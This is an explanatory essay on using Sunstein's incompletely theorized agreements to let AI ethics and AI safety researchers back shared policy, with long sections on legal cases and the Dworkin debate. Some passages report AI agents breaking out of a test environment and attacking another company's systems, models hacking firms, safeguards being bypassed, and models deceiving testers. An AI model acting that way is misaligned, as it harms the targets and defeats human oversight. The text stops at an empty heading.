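# Incompletely theorized agreement as a basis for joint AI policy

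## The division over AI risks and the proposal to agree on policy anyway

People reach an incompletely theorized agreement when they agree on a result or rule but not on the deeper reasons for it. The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it to describe how judges decide cases without resolving questions of moral philosophy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, by which they mean concrete measures that shape AI, from codes of conduct and standards to legislation. The field was roughly split between people worried about the harm AI does now and people worried about what more capable AI might do later. Stix and Maas thought both groups could support some of the same policies for different reasons.

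### The ethics faction and the safety faction

The ethics faction consists of researchers and advocates who prioritize AI's present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the New York policy institute AI Now, set out its concerns in full in *Artificial Power*. They write that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Banks, employers, courts and immigration agencies apply it to people who often cannot see it, understand it or appeal against it. They also fear the power of the few companies that own the data and computing capacity that everyone else depends on.

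Brennan and colleagues draw their evidence from more than a decade of systems in use, including software that manages workers and New York's MyCity project, which cost the public millions of dollars and, they say, brought no tangible benefit. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes a similar standard of proof, based on what systems can do and how people really use them rather than how someone imagines they might be used. Brennan and colleagues want government to firmly ban the most harmful uses, regulate every stage of a system's life, and stop companies from evaluating their own products. They also look to organized workers.

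The safety faction consists of researchers and advocates who prioritize severe risks from more capable AI. They fear that people will lose control of systems that can outsmart them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making models pursue the aims their makers intend. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

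No record of past cases can support or refute an estimate like that, so the safety faction reasons from forecasts, theory and failures that researchers observe in today's models. Much of the dispute is about those failures. Stix and Maas ask whether they are small-scale previews of the trouble people would have in controlling advanced AI, or whether that inference goes too far. Policymakers face a practical version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

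The safety faction mainly wants AI development to slow down. NPR (2025) described campaigners who want developers to "hit the brakes", including Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace, cooperation between companies and between countries, and more outside observers.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and engineers 3.57. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. The academics and engineers do not represent the ethics faction, so the survey does not measure the split directly. But it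 suggests that people can disagree greatly about the size of a risk and still think it deserves some work.

Stix and Maas call the ethics faction's concerns near-term and the safety faction's long-term, but they describe the split as "fuzzy". They cite Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, who argued in 2020 that people differ along at least four scales: how capable the AI they have in mind is, which impacts they care about, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are.

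The labels now fit less well, because present systems raise both kinds of concern. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists some of the year's events. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. Anthropic reported that people had got around its safeguards and used its models for cyberattacks, misinformation and mass surveillance. The first two are the loss of control that the safety faction had warned about, and mass surveillance has concerned the ethics faction from the start. The safety faction's concerns are also no longer clearly long-term. According to Franzen, Amodei wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

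Many people fit neither description well. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the position of a group that works on present harms and takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets most of the attention. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accepts some safety concerns as real, rejects extinction claims as unsubstantiated, and points to established methods of risk assessment. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices where others see two opposing sides. The names "ethics faction" and "safety faction" are still useful if they refer to what a person puts first rather than to everything that person believes.

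### How separate the factions are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the split. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics or safety, held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

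Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of all terms it matched. They classed a paper with a score of 1 as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored authors the same way, using each author's combined papers. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

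Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same group. For safety authors alone the share was 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. (The total exceeds both because a link between the groups lowers each group's share but counts only once in the total.)

The three percentages fit together exactly if the network contains only two groups, but Roytburg and Miller counted 51% of these authors as mixed. The calculation must have included the mixed authors, because without them there would be no links between the groups. Two people with pure records on opposite sides cannot have written a paper together, since that paper would count in both records. It seems that the calculation assigned each mixed author to one side, so about half of the people in the network may be less separate than the headline figure implies.

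Another reason co-authors share a label is that the paper linking them counts toward both their scores. Random pairing would keep about half of the links inside a group. The excess over one half comes partly from real separation and partly from this effect, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much comes from each. The share of papers that matched terms from both lists avoids this problem. It was only 9.5%, or 609 of 6,442.

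Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. The table behind this claim is about authors, not papers. It shows that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. The concentration therefore comes almost entirely from a few people in the network having very many co-authors, and it would exist even without the two factions.

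In the December 2025 preprint, Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other in five steps along the network. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of two closed camps.

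Co-authorship cannot show whether people cooperate on policy. Two organizations can testify for the same bill or sit on the same standards committee without writing a conference paper together. Many of the people who do such work are lawyers, campaigners or union staff, who rarely publish at machine-learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller treat co-authorship as a sign of direct partnership and say that it misses other kinds of intellectual exchange. Stix and Maas only need people to support the same measure, which requires less cooperation than a research partnership.

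*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzed 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% scored low on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this disengagement and describe it as a deliberate refusal. The scores do not show that it was deliberate, because a technical paper with no occasion to discuss the other field scores the same as one whose author avoids the subject on purpose.

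The topics of the papers are more encouraging for anyone who wants joint policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though they approach these problems differently. On governance, ethics papers mostly deal with who is liable when a system does harm, and safety papers with how to keep the system reliable throughout its life. Both fields also study models whose makers release the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. Ethics researchers are chiefly concerned with accountability for these models, and safety researchers with their misuse. Researchers in the two fields therefore find some of the same gaps in the rules but want to fill them for different reasons.

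### The proposal of 2021

Stix and Maas published their proposal in January 2021 in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Charlotte Stix was a doctoral candidate in philosophy and ethics at Eindhoven University of Technology. While writing the paper, she also coordinated the European Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Matthijs Maas was a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and had worked on the paper under a doctoral grant from the University of Copenhagen. They proposed that the two factions agree on particular policies for selected issues without resolving their disagreement about the reasons. They took no position on which risks are more urgent or more plausible. The proposal rests on the assumption that experts influence policy much more as a united front than as scattered groups.

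In earlier papers, Seth Baum (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) had urged the two sides to work together or at least to describe their differences more exactly.

A simple case illustrates what Stix and Maas had in mind. Suppose a legislature considers requiring an outside auditor to test an AI model before its developer may sell it. A lawyer who represents rejected job applicants supports the rule because she thinks developers have little reason to look hard for discrimination in their own products. A researcher who fears losing control of AI supports it because he thinks a developer racing its rivals will overlook signs that a model deceives its testers. Although she may consider his fear far-fetched and he may think her problem is small by comparison, both can ask the legislature to pass the rule without first changing the other's mind.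 They will have more to discuss when the rule has to specify what the auditor should test for.

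## How agreement without shared reasons works in law

Judges are often in the same position as the lawyer and the safety researcher who both want outside audits of AI models. A court with several members must decide who wins a case, usually soon, even if the members disagree about what justice requires. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, Sunstein (1994) argued that people this divided can still produce law because they usually agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave the larger questions open. He developed the account in a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review* and returned to it in a 2007 essay on constitutional law.

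Sunstein meant this mainly as a description of what British and American judges already do. He begins the lectures with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who also thought that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles.

### Where the agreement stops

A person who had completely theorized a subject would hold a general theory and accept every step leading from it to a concrete conclusion. Sunstein thinks people rarely do this, even on their own. The agreements he describes differ in whether people share the theory, the steps or the conclusion.

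People sometimes agree on an abstraction but not on what it requires in particular cases. They may all agree that murder is wrong, for example, but disagree about abortion. Such agreements helped Eastern European countries adopt constitutions after communism, with broad provisions whose meaning people later disputed. Legislators also rely on them when they set up regulators. They may tell an agency to require whatever is "feasible", or to leave "a margin of safety", when they could not have agreed on a limit for any one chemical. Much of the important work is then left to the officials who choose the limit, who were not parties to the agreement.

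People can also agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. One of Sunstein's examples is the principle that government may not discriminate by race. People can accept it without sharing a theory of equality, and still disagree about whether it allows affirmative action or whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe.

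Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular result, together with a low-level principle that accounts for it. He finds such agreements in legislation as well as in court. For example, people can support the same statute protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have obligations to nature, others want to keep ecosystems stable, and still others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine.

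In court, the result is a judgment about who wins. In 1992, the US Supreme Court declined to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting abortion. Sunstein lists several reasons a judge might have for keeping *Roe*, including respect for precedent, women's equality, privacy, and doubt that restrictions would protect fetuses. Any one of these was enough for a judge to support the result, but a majority of the Court had to have at least one, and in 2022 a Court with different members overruled *Roe*.

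In later versions of his account, Sunstein adds a limiting case in which people agree on a result and give no reason. Juries usually do this, and twelve jurors may reach the same verdict for twelve different reasons. Any reason is more general than the result it supports, so people who give one commit themselves to a view about other cases. A jury avoids that commitment, but nobody can use its verdict as a guide to later cases.

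People who reach an incompletely theorized agreement on a result each think the result is right, while people who compromise accept a result they still think is partly wrong. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, takes his example of compromise from a British committee on human embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The majority recommended allowing the research for 14 days after fertilization and forbidding it after that. People who gave an embryo the moral status of an adult could accept this only by conceding something they thought important, and so could people who cared most about the medical benefits. Real coalitions often mix agreement and compromise, since a person may support a bill partly because she believes in it and partly because nothing better will pass.

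### Conceptual descent and the use of silence

Suppose a company uses explosives to clear rock. It takes every reasonable precaution and still cracks the foundations of a nearby house. Three judges have to decide whether the company must pay for the damage.

Three judges who start by asking what accident law is for may never finish. One thinks the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions, another that it should place losses on those who can best bear them, and the third that it should protect people's basic rights. Sunstein mentions efficiency, distribution and rights as three starting points from which people arrive at strict liability, the rule that someone who causes harm must pay for it even if they were not careless.

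The judges can instead ask whether this company should pay for this damage. In the 2007 essay, Sunstein calls this move from a disputed abstraction to a more particular question "conceptual descent". All three judges may answer yes. The first expects a company that has to pay to blast only when the work is worth more than the damage. The second notes that the company can spread the cost over its customers, which the homeowner cannot do. The third thinks the homeowner has a right to an intact house and did nothing to forfeit that right.

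Conceptual descent can help people find an answer they already share, but they do not always share one. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse lifesaving blood transfusions, as other adult Witnesses could. The question was already narrow, but some physicians regarded the fetus as a second patient, and for them that changed the answer. The committee finally gave up on a policy. It described the competing principles and left each decision to the patient and her doctor.

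If the three judges agree, they have to write an opinion. They might write that anyone who uses explosives near houses must pay for the damage, however careful they were. They would not say whether the reason is efficiency, distribution or rights. In the 2007 essay, Sunstein treats this silence about basic questions as a device people use to reach agreement despite their differences.

Judges almost always give some reason for a decision and leave out only the theory that would ultimately justify that reason. They need not deceive anyone, because each judge can defend a favorite theory in a book or lecture and keep it out of the joint opinion. But Sunstein acknowledges in a footnote that members of a court may each want to make their own rationale part of the law, and may bargain or act strategically to do so. He leaves the study of that bargaining to others.

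Some people are confident in a judgment without having a theory to explain it. Sunstein compares them to someone who knows that dropped objects fall without knowing why. A judge can be certain that government should pay for property it takes, yet have no general account of property. Conceptual descent therefore helps people who are undecided about the theory as well as those who disagree about it.

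Sunstein treats "low-level" as a relative term, like "big" or "old". The principle about explosives is low-level compared with a theory of economic efficiency, but quite general compared with the judgment that this company owes this homeowner money. He admits that no algorithm separates the levels. He uses "low-level principle" to mean a justification that is compatible with one or more large theories but that people do not present as following from any particular one.

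Sunstein wants judges to give the least abstract reason that will decide the case, but some disputes require a more general reason than others. Suppose the company points out that drivers generally pay for accidents only if they were careless, and asks for the same treatment. The judges now have to explain how explosives differ from cars. They might answer that blasting is unusually dangerous even when people do it carefully. That reason is more general than their original one, but all three can still accept it.

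### Rules and analogies

Sunstein considers rules and analogies the two most important methods by which lawyers settle disputes without agreeing on first principles.

Once a legislature has set a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, a judge can find that a driver broke it without having a view on why the state should punish anyone. People can agree that the rule binds them without a theory of why rules bind. They can agree on what it means when they agree on little else, and they can even have different reasons for thinking it is a good rule. Similarly, if the law defines disability precisely enough, an official who decides on disability benefits can apply the definition without deciding which disabled people deserve what.

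The speed limit and the instruction to require whatever is "feasible" are both rules in the ordinary sense, but only the speed limit is precise enough to settle what happens in most cases, so people who agree to the vaguer instruction have postponed their dispute.

When no rule applies, people can reason by analogy. They start from a case they feel sure about and ask whether a harder case resembles it in the ways that matter. Suppose a careful owner's reservoir bursts and floods a neighbor's land. The three judges can ask whether keeping a reservoir is more like blasting or more like driving. If they all think it is more like blasting, they can make the owner pay without settling what accident law is for.

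The judges still have to decide which similarities matter, however, and this may revive the old disagreement. The judge concerned with efficiency may want to know whether the neighbor could have prevented the damage more cheaply than the owner. The judge concerned with rights may think this is irrelevant. Sunstein acknowledges that people may turn to general theory because low-level reasoning gives a poor account of which similarities are relevant.

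People can also agree on an analogy and all be wrong. Sunstein imagines officials who agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is analogous to a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces, although the differences may matter more than the similarities. Agreement about a rule doesn't make the rule good either. A law forbidding anyone under twenty to work would be bad even if everyone understood it.

### The US Sentencing Commission

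Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to reduce large differences in the sentences federal judges gave for similar crimes. Its seven members had to write national guidelines. One of them was Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice. Sunstein relies on Breyer's account of how the commission did it.

Some people urged the commission to give offenders their "just deserts", which meant ranking crimes by severity and punishing them accordingly. But the members ranked crimes differently. Sunstein explains that trying to combine their rankings could have made punishments more and more severe, though nobody had argued for such severity overall. Whenever the commission considered another crime, some member might have insisted that it was worse than the ones already on the list.

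Other people wanted the commission to base sentences on deterrence, so that each punishment would prevent enough crime to justify it. But no evidence was detailed enough to show how much crime a somewhat longer sentence prevents. Sunstein adds that the seven members would probably never have accepted deterrence as the whole purpose of punishment.

The commission therefore adopted no general view of what punishment is for. It based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences and gave narrow reasons where it departed from them. For example, it wanted tougher sentences for tax evasion, fraud and some other economic crimes because it considered them serious and thought judges had given too many of these offenders only probation. Members who believed in desert and members who believed in deterrence could both accept this approach.

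The numbers from past practice already existed, so no member had to propose them and the commission did not have to favor any member's theory. But the average also preserved any faults in the old sentences. Sunstein concedes that the commission may have incorporated judgments based on ignorance or prejudice. If judges had punished one group of people too harshly, the average would include the excess, and the members could agree on it without asking whether it was fair to defendants from that group.

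### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Forty-eight countries voted for it, none voted against, and eight abstained, among them the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deliberately kept some of their reasons out of the text. An earlier version of the first article named nature as the source of human reason and conscience, and Brazil's delegation wanted to add that God had created people in his image. The delegates left out both nature and God and adopted an article that attributes reason and conscience to all human beings without giving a source, so both religious and secular governments could vote for it.

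The best-known description of this kind of agreement comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. In his introduction to a 1949 UNESCO collection of essays on human rights, he told of a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

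Sunstein uses the Declaration as an example in the 2007 essay and describes Maritain as closely involved in it. But the historian Samuel Moyn points out in an interview, the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*, that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, although he probably wrote more in favor of human rights than any other intellectual of the time. Maritain's story is also second-hand, and he set it at a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions, whereas the Declaration was drafted in the UN's Commission on Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt.

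The essays that Maritain introduced came from UNESCO's 1947–48 survey. UNESCO quotes the claim by its coordinator, Jacques Havet, that the answers reflected "nearly all ideological approaches". Some scholars later cited the survey as proof that every culture already accepted the principles behind human rights. Goodale examined the archives for *Letters to the Contrary* and considers this implausible. Besides the 30 responses in the 1949 book, he found 22 more, along with letters from people who had refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Many others, particularly on the left, regarded human rights as an obsolete idea from the eighteenth century.

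The survey is therefore weak evidence that people around the world agreed on a list of rights for different reasons. The drafting and the vote are better evidence, though only of what governments were willing to endorse.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) asks what a genuine worldwide agreement on human rights would require. He starts from overlapping consensus, John Rawls's term for shared principles of justice that people endorse from different moral or religious outlooks. He quotes Maritain, who was certain that only his own justification of human rights was true but was content to agree in practice with people equally certain of theirs.

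Taylor then separates norms from the legal form and the philosophy that Western talk of rights combines with them. Every society forbids at least some killing, but stating this as "I have a right to life" adds that the right belongs to me, so I can in principle waive it, and that I have a role in enforcing it. In the philosophy, individuals have rights before there is any society, and political authority depends on their consent. Taylor thinks that people could adopt either the legal form or the philosophy without the other, and that they could share a norm without sharing either. According to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a report on the workshop where Taylor presented the paper, he gave the example of Buddhists, whose reverence for life supports some of the same protections as Western humanism.

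This makes Maritain's story look too simple. The people in it left their reasons unstated, but they still had to word their agreement, and "rights" already contains part of one tradition's view. Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, objected both to Western legal culture, which he thought too individualistic, and to the philosophy behind it. Taylor suspects that both would have to change before everyone could agree freely. He is not sure that a neutral vocabulary exists, since "dignity" may be too Western and "well-being" too vague, but he adds that the lack of one would not matter much if people could agree on norms of conduct.

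Donald Emmerson, another workshop participant, noted that the proposal came out of a liberal democratic setting. In an authoritarian state, people have much less room to work out such an agreement.

In Sunstein's terms, the Declaration is mostly an agreement on abstractions and mid-level principles. Governments could vote for a right to life without agreeing about capital punishment. The federal sentencing guidelines, by contrast, gave judges a range of months in prison.

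### The commission behind the Belmont Report

In 1974 Congress created a national commission to study the ethics of research on human beings. One reason was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors had left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and the other six were non-scientists, including lawyers and theologians. The commission had to recommend when researchers could use young children, prisoners and other vulnerable people as subjects.

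The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on the commission's staff. His 1981 essay, *The Tyranny of Principles*, describes what he saw, and Benjamin quotes its central passage as an example of overlapping consensus. *Equity and Principles* (Toulmin, 1982) gives much the same account. The commissioners nearly always came close to agreement, even on details such as the consent procedures for research with five-year-olds. Many onlookers had expected a hopeless argument, and one joked that the commission would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five, but the scientists never sided together against the other commissioners.

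According to Toulmin, the commissioners agreed as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones, which is the method Sunstein calls analogy. In a 2004 interview for the US health department (HHS), Toulmin described the Tuskegee study as a backstop for their discussions. Nobody would defend it, so the commissioners could compare less obvious cases with it.

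The commissioners began to disagree when they explained their recommendations. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their recommendations than of any principle that supposedly supported them. He suspected that people cite principles mainly to connect a moral judgment to the rest of what they believe, and that the judgment would be no weaker without those principles.

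That is a stronger claim than Sunstein's argument needs, which is only that people can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Toulmin doubts that the theory much influenced the conclusions of even the person who held it. His evidence does not establish this, because a commissioner could be surer of a conclusion than of Catholic doctrine and still have reached it through a Catholic education. Toulmin was also far from neutral. He used the commission's experience to argue against relying on principles in law and ethics generally, and he and one of the commissioners, Albert Jonsen, later wrote a book defending case-by-case reasoning.

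The commission is best known today for a statement of principles. Congress had required it to explore the "basic ethical principles" of research, as the philosopher Tom Beauchamp notes, and the commissioners named three in the Belmont Report of 1978. Respect for persons applies to informed consent, beneficence to the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice to the choice of subjects.

The commissioners could agree on these principles too, but the principles do not settle cases in which they conflict. For example, a study might greatly benefit sick children in the future but require subjects too young to consent, so that beneficence is a reason to go ahead and respect for persons a reason to hesitate. When asked in the 2004 interview how far the commissioners had agreed on applying the principles, Toulmin said they had been too easily satisfied with formulating them and had not thought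 enough about how to balance them in particular situations.

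## Whether agreement without theory is justified

People often act together without a shared theory, but that does not show they should. A judge who stops at a narrow reason may have overlooked something that further thought would reveal. Sunstein admits that people usually regard a judgment without a theory behind it as unfinished. His Tanner Lectures give seven reasons for thinking such a judgment can be good enough, at least in court. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that judges cannot always stop at a narrow reason, because they may need a more general one to know whether the narrow one is any good.

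### Sunstein's seven reasons

The most obvious reason for agreement without theory is that people who disagree deeply still have disputes to settle. Sunstein argues that society could not be stable if every dispute reopened their fundamental disagreements. Any group that has to make decisions faces this problem, and it is severe for courts.

Leaving the theory out can also be a form of respect. People who disagree about the Middle East sometimes agree not to discuss it much, out of regard for each other's convictions. Sunstein thinks judges have even more reason to hold back. A judge who wants to uphold *Roe* can cite precedent without telling opponents of abortion that a fetus is not a human being. Sunstein grants that open disagreement sometimes shows respect too.

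Sunstein also doubts that any single theory is right about a large area of law. If free speech exists only to serve democracy, it is clear why the state may not silence its critics, but less clear why it may not ban an abstract painting. People value speech for several reasons, and Sunstein thinks judges are more likely to notice them all if they start from particular disputes. This reason for caution applies even to a judge who sits alone. It is weaker against a theory that recognizes many values. Sunstein answers that people could build and defend such a theory only by looking at particular cases, but they would then be using the cases as evidence for a theory rather than doing without one.

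Three of Sunstein's reasons (disagreement, respect and the variety of values) matter wherever people have to act together. The other four depend more on the position of judges.

People who lose a court case lose less if the court gives a narrow reason. They "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein puts it, and they may win next time because the court has not rejected their deepest convictions. If a court upheld a tax on the ground that people own only what the legislature lets them own, believers in a natural right to property would lose much more than the tax case. A court's reasons have this effect because later courts follow them, whereas a legislator's speech about the purpose of a tax binds nobody.

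Narrow reasons also leave room for moral change. A court with a complete theory of equality might freeze the law at the moment it adopted the theory. Lawyers once took for granted that laws on gay relationships were like laws on incest, but many people later found the comparison bizarre. A court that has reasoned only by analogy can drop a bad analogy and keep the rest of its decisions. But general theories have also changed the law, and Sunstein himself mentions their role in the Civil War and the women's movement. He says judges should perhaps adopt a high-level theory of equality if it is right, but he doubts they would find it while deciding cases or manage to put it into practice.

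Judges also have limited time and ability, and a rule they can apply may serve them better than a correct theory. Sunstein's example is the *Miranda* warnings, which American police must give before they question a suspect in custody and which are meant to ensure that confessions are voluntary. Suppose philosophers worked out exactly what makes a confession voluntary. Some confessions made after the warnings would fail their test, and some made without them would pass. Sunstein would still keep the warnings, because police and courts can use them and they separate voluntary from involuntary confessions well enough.

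The last reason, fit with precedent, applies almost entirely to judges. They have to treat most earlier decisions as settled, and many judges made those decisions for reasons that do not form a single system. Someone who wanted the whole law to follow from one principle would have to discard many of those decisions. A legislature can repeal an old law because it dislikes the principle behind it.

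Sunstein says that democratic politics differs from the courts. Judges avoid large theories partly because they lack a democratic mandate and the means to carry out large reforms, and because they may not see how changing one rule affects the rest of the system. In politics, there is no taboo on appealing to a general view of what is right. Sunstein thinks incompletely theorized agreements may also have virtues in politics, at work and in families, but he does not argue for this in detail. His case is therefore much stronger for courts than for other settings.

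### Dworkin's objection

Dworkin made his case against Sunstein in a lecture at Arizona State University called "In Praise of Theory". Sunstein (1997) replied with *From Theory to Practice* in the university's law journal. The two were still arguing in 2006, when Dworkin reprinted the lecture in *Justice in Robes* and Sunstein reviewed the book.

Dworkin's main point is that a narrow judgment has to survive comparison with other cases, and nobody can know in advance how general the comparison will become. In one of his examples, a woman takes a drug that several companies make, and it harms her. She cannot show whose pills she took, so she asks each company to pay in proportion to its share of sales.

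Suppose the three judges who made the blasting company pay for the cracked foundations now hear her case. Their narrow reason was that anyone who uses explosives near houses must pay for the damage. To apply it to drugs, they have to ask why the blasting company had to pay. If it had to pay because it caused the damage, the woman probably loses, since she cannot prove that any particular company harmed her. If it had to pay so that companies would take the cost of accidents into account, she may win, because over many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills do. The judges could agree about the explosives without choosing between these explanations, but they have to choose to decide her case. The California Supreme Court faced this problem in 1980 and, by four votes to three, allowed claims of this kind against makers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant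 women.

Dworkin called the move from a particular case to more general principles "justificatory ascent". Dorf (2013), in *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror*, applies the phrase to Dworkin's own career, which began with questions such as what the Constitution means by "cruel" punishments and led him to the nature of truth and eventually to free will. Dworkin thought ordinary judges needed to turn to more general principles only when a case gave them reason to. He invented Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and ability, to show what a complete justification would look like.

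The objection also applies to analogies, which Sunstein relies on heavily. *Virtues and Verdicts*, Sunstein's review of the book in The New Republic, quotes Dworkin's remark that "analogies without principles are blind". An abortion is in some ways like infanticide, in others like removing an appendix, and in others like destroying a work of art. Judges can hardly choose among these comparisons without some view of what a fetus is.

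Sunstein agrees that an analogy needs a principle, but replies that some principles are much less controversial than others and that judges can often decide a case with one of those. For example, in a 1986 case that Sunstein discusses in the Tanner Lectures, a Kentucky court had to decide whether a law against selling babies also prohibited paying a surrogate mother. The majority needed some idea of why the law existed, and found one in the risks to the child and the pressure on poor parents. Surrogacy might differ in both respects, since the child would not exist without the arrangement. The majority concluded that the legislators had not considered surrogacy, and left it to them to decide whether to ban it. The judges did not need a theory of what money should be able to buy.

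But the dissenting judges made the same comparison and thought surrogacy had all the dangers of selling babies. The case supports Sunstein's claim that judges can reason at this level, but gives less support to the hope that they will reach agreement by reasoning this way.

### Mistakes, facts and the limits of each argument

Sunstein's 2006 review in The New Republic relies more on judges' mistakes than on their disagreements. Dworkin wanted judges to look for the principle that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. He thought this method supported a right to a doctor's help in dying, and that the Supreme Court was wrong to reject one. Sunstein accepts that judges have to fit and justify past decisions, and that any method of interpreting a constitution needs a moral or political defense. But he thinks the best defense may favor a method that keeps judges away from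 large moral questions, because judges answer them unreliably. His examples include Court decisions that struck down a minimum wage, limits on working hours and campaign finance reform. Sunstein is confident that Dworkin would reject most of the decisions on his list.

The list leaves out the Court's successes, such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. In the review, Sunstein does not try to compare the mistakes of narrow reasoning with those of more ambitious reasoning, or to count the bad laws that cautious judges left in place. He would have to do both to show that narrow reasoning is safer.

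Avoiding broad theory does not guarantee modest results. The New Republic's *The Age of Mixed Results*, a review of one of Sunstein's books on judging, describes the Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist as less willing than earlier Courts to create broad rights of personal autonomy but far more willing to strike down federal laws. The Court struck down four federal laws in its 1997 term.

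Sunstein also thinks that people who can't agree on theory can sometimes agree because of facts. The judge and scholar Richard Posner wanted courts to consider the consequences of their decisions instead of moral theory. Dworkin objected that nobody can say which consequences are best without a moral view. Sunstein grants this in The New Republic, but points out that people with very different moral views might all oppose a large increase in the minimum wage if they learned that it would reduce employment. This works best when the effects are mostly good or mostly bad. If a few people lost their jobs and many others got a raise, people would have to decide how to weigh the losses against the gains, and as Dworkin argued, they would need a moral view to do that.

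Dorf, a law professor, defends Sunstein in a different way. He thinks Dworkin's criticism missed the main point that people often cannot agree on a deep justification, whether or not one would be better. If they are no more likely to agree about the nature of truth than about same-sex marriage, it does little good to tell them that the first dispute underlies the second. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, avoids this problem because he decides alone. Dworkin was asking whether moral and legal questions have right answers, while Dorf thinks the practical problem is which institutions should decide them, and how, when people disagree.

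Dorf's defense works for the opinion that judges sign together, but it doesn't settle what each judge should think about alone. Dworkin has the better argument on that question. If a judge suspects that her narrow reason would have absurd results in other cases, she should think the problem through, even if her colleagues would never put her conclusion in a joint opinion. Sunstein's argument is better when the judges have all done this and still hold three different theories, because the owner of the damaged house needs an answer and more philosophical debate is unlikely to produce one.

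Stopping at narrow reasons makes settled decisions harder to criticize over the longer run. The constitutional scholar James Fleming describes the path from Sunstein's 1993 book *The Partial Constitution* to his later minimalism as an odyssey of the "incredible shrinking constitutional theory". The earlier book offered a general account of the Constitution as a framework for democratic deliberation. Someone with such an account can argue that a whole line of settled cases is wrong, which is much harder for someone who treats those cases as fixed points.

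### What Sunstein concedes

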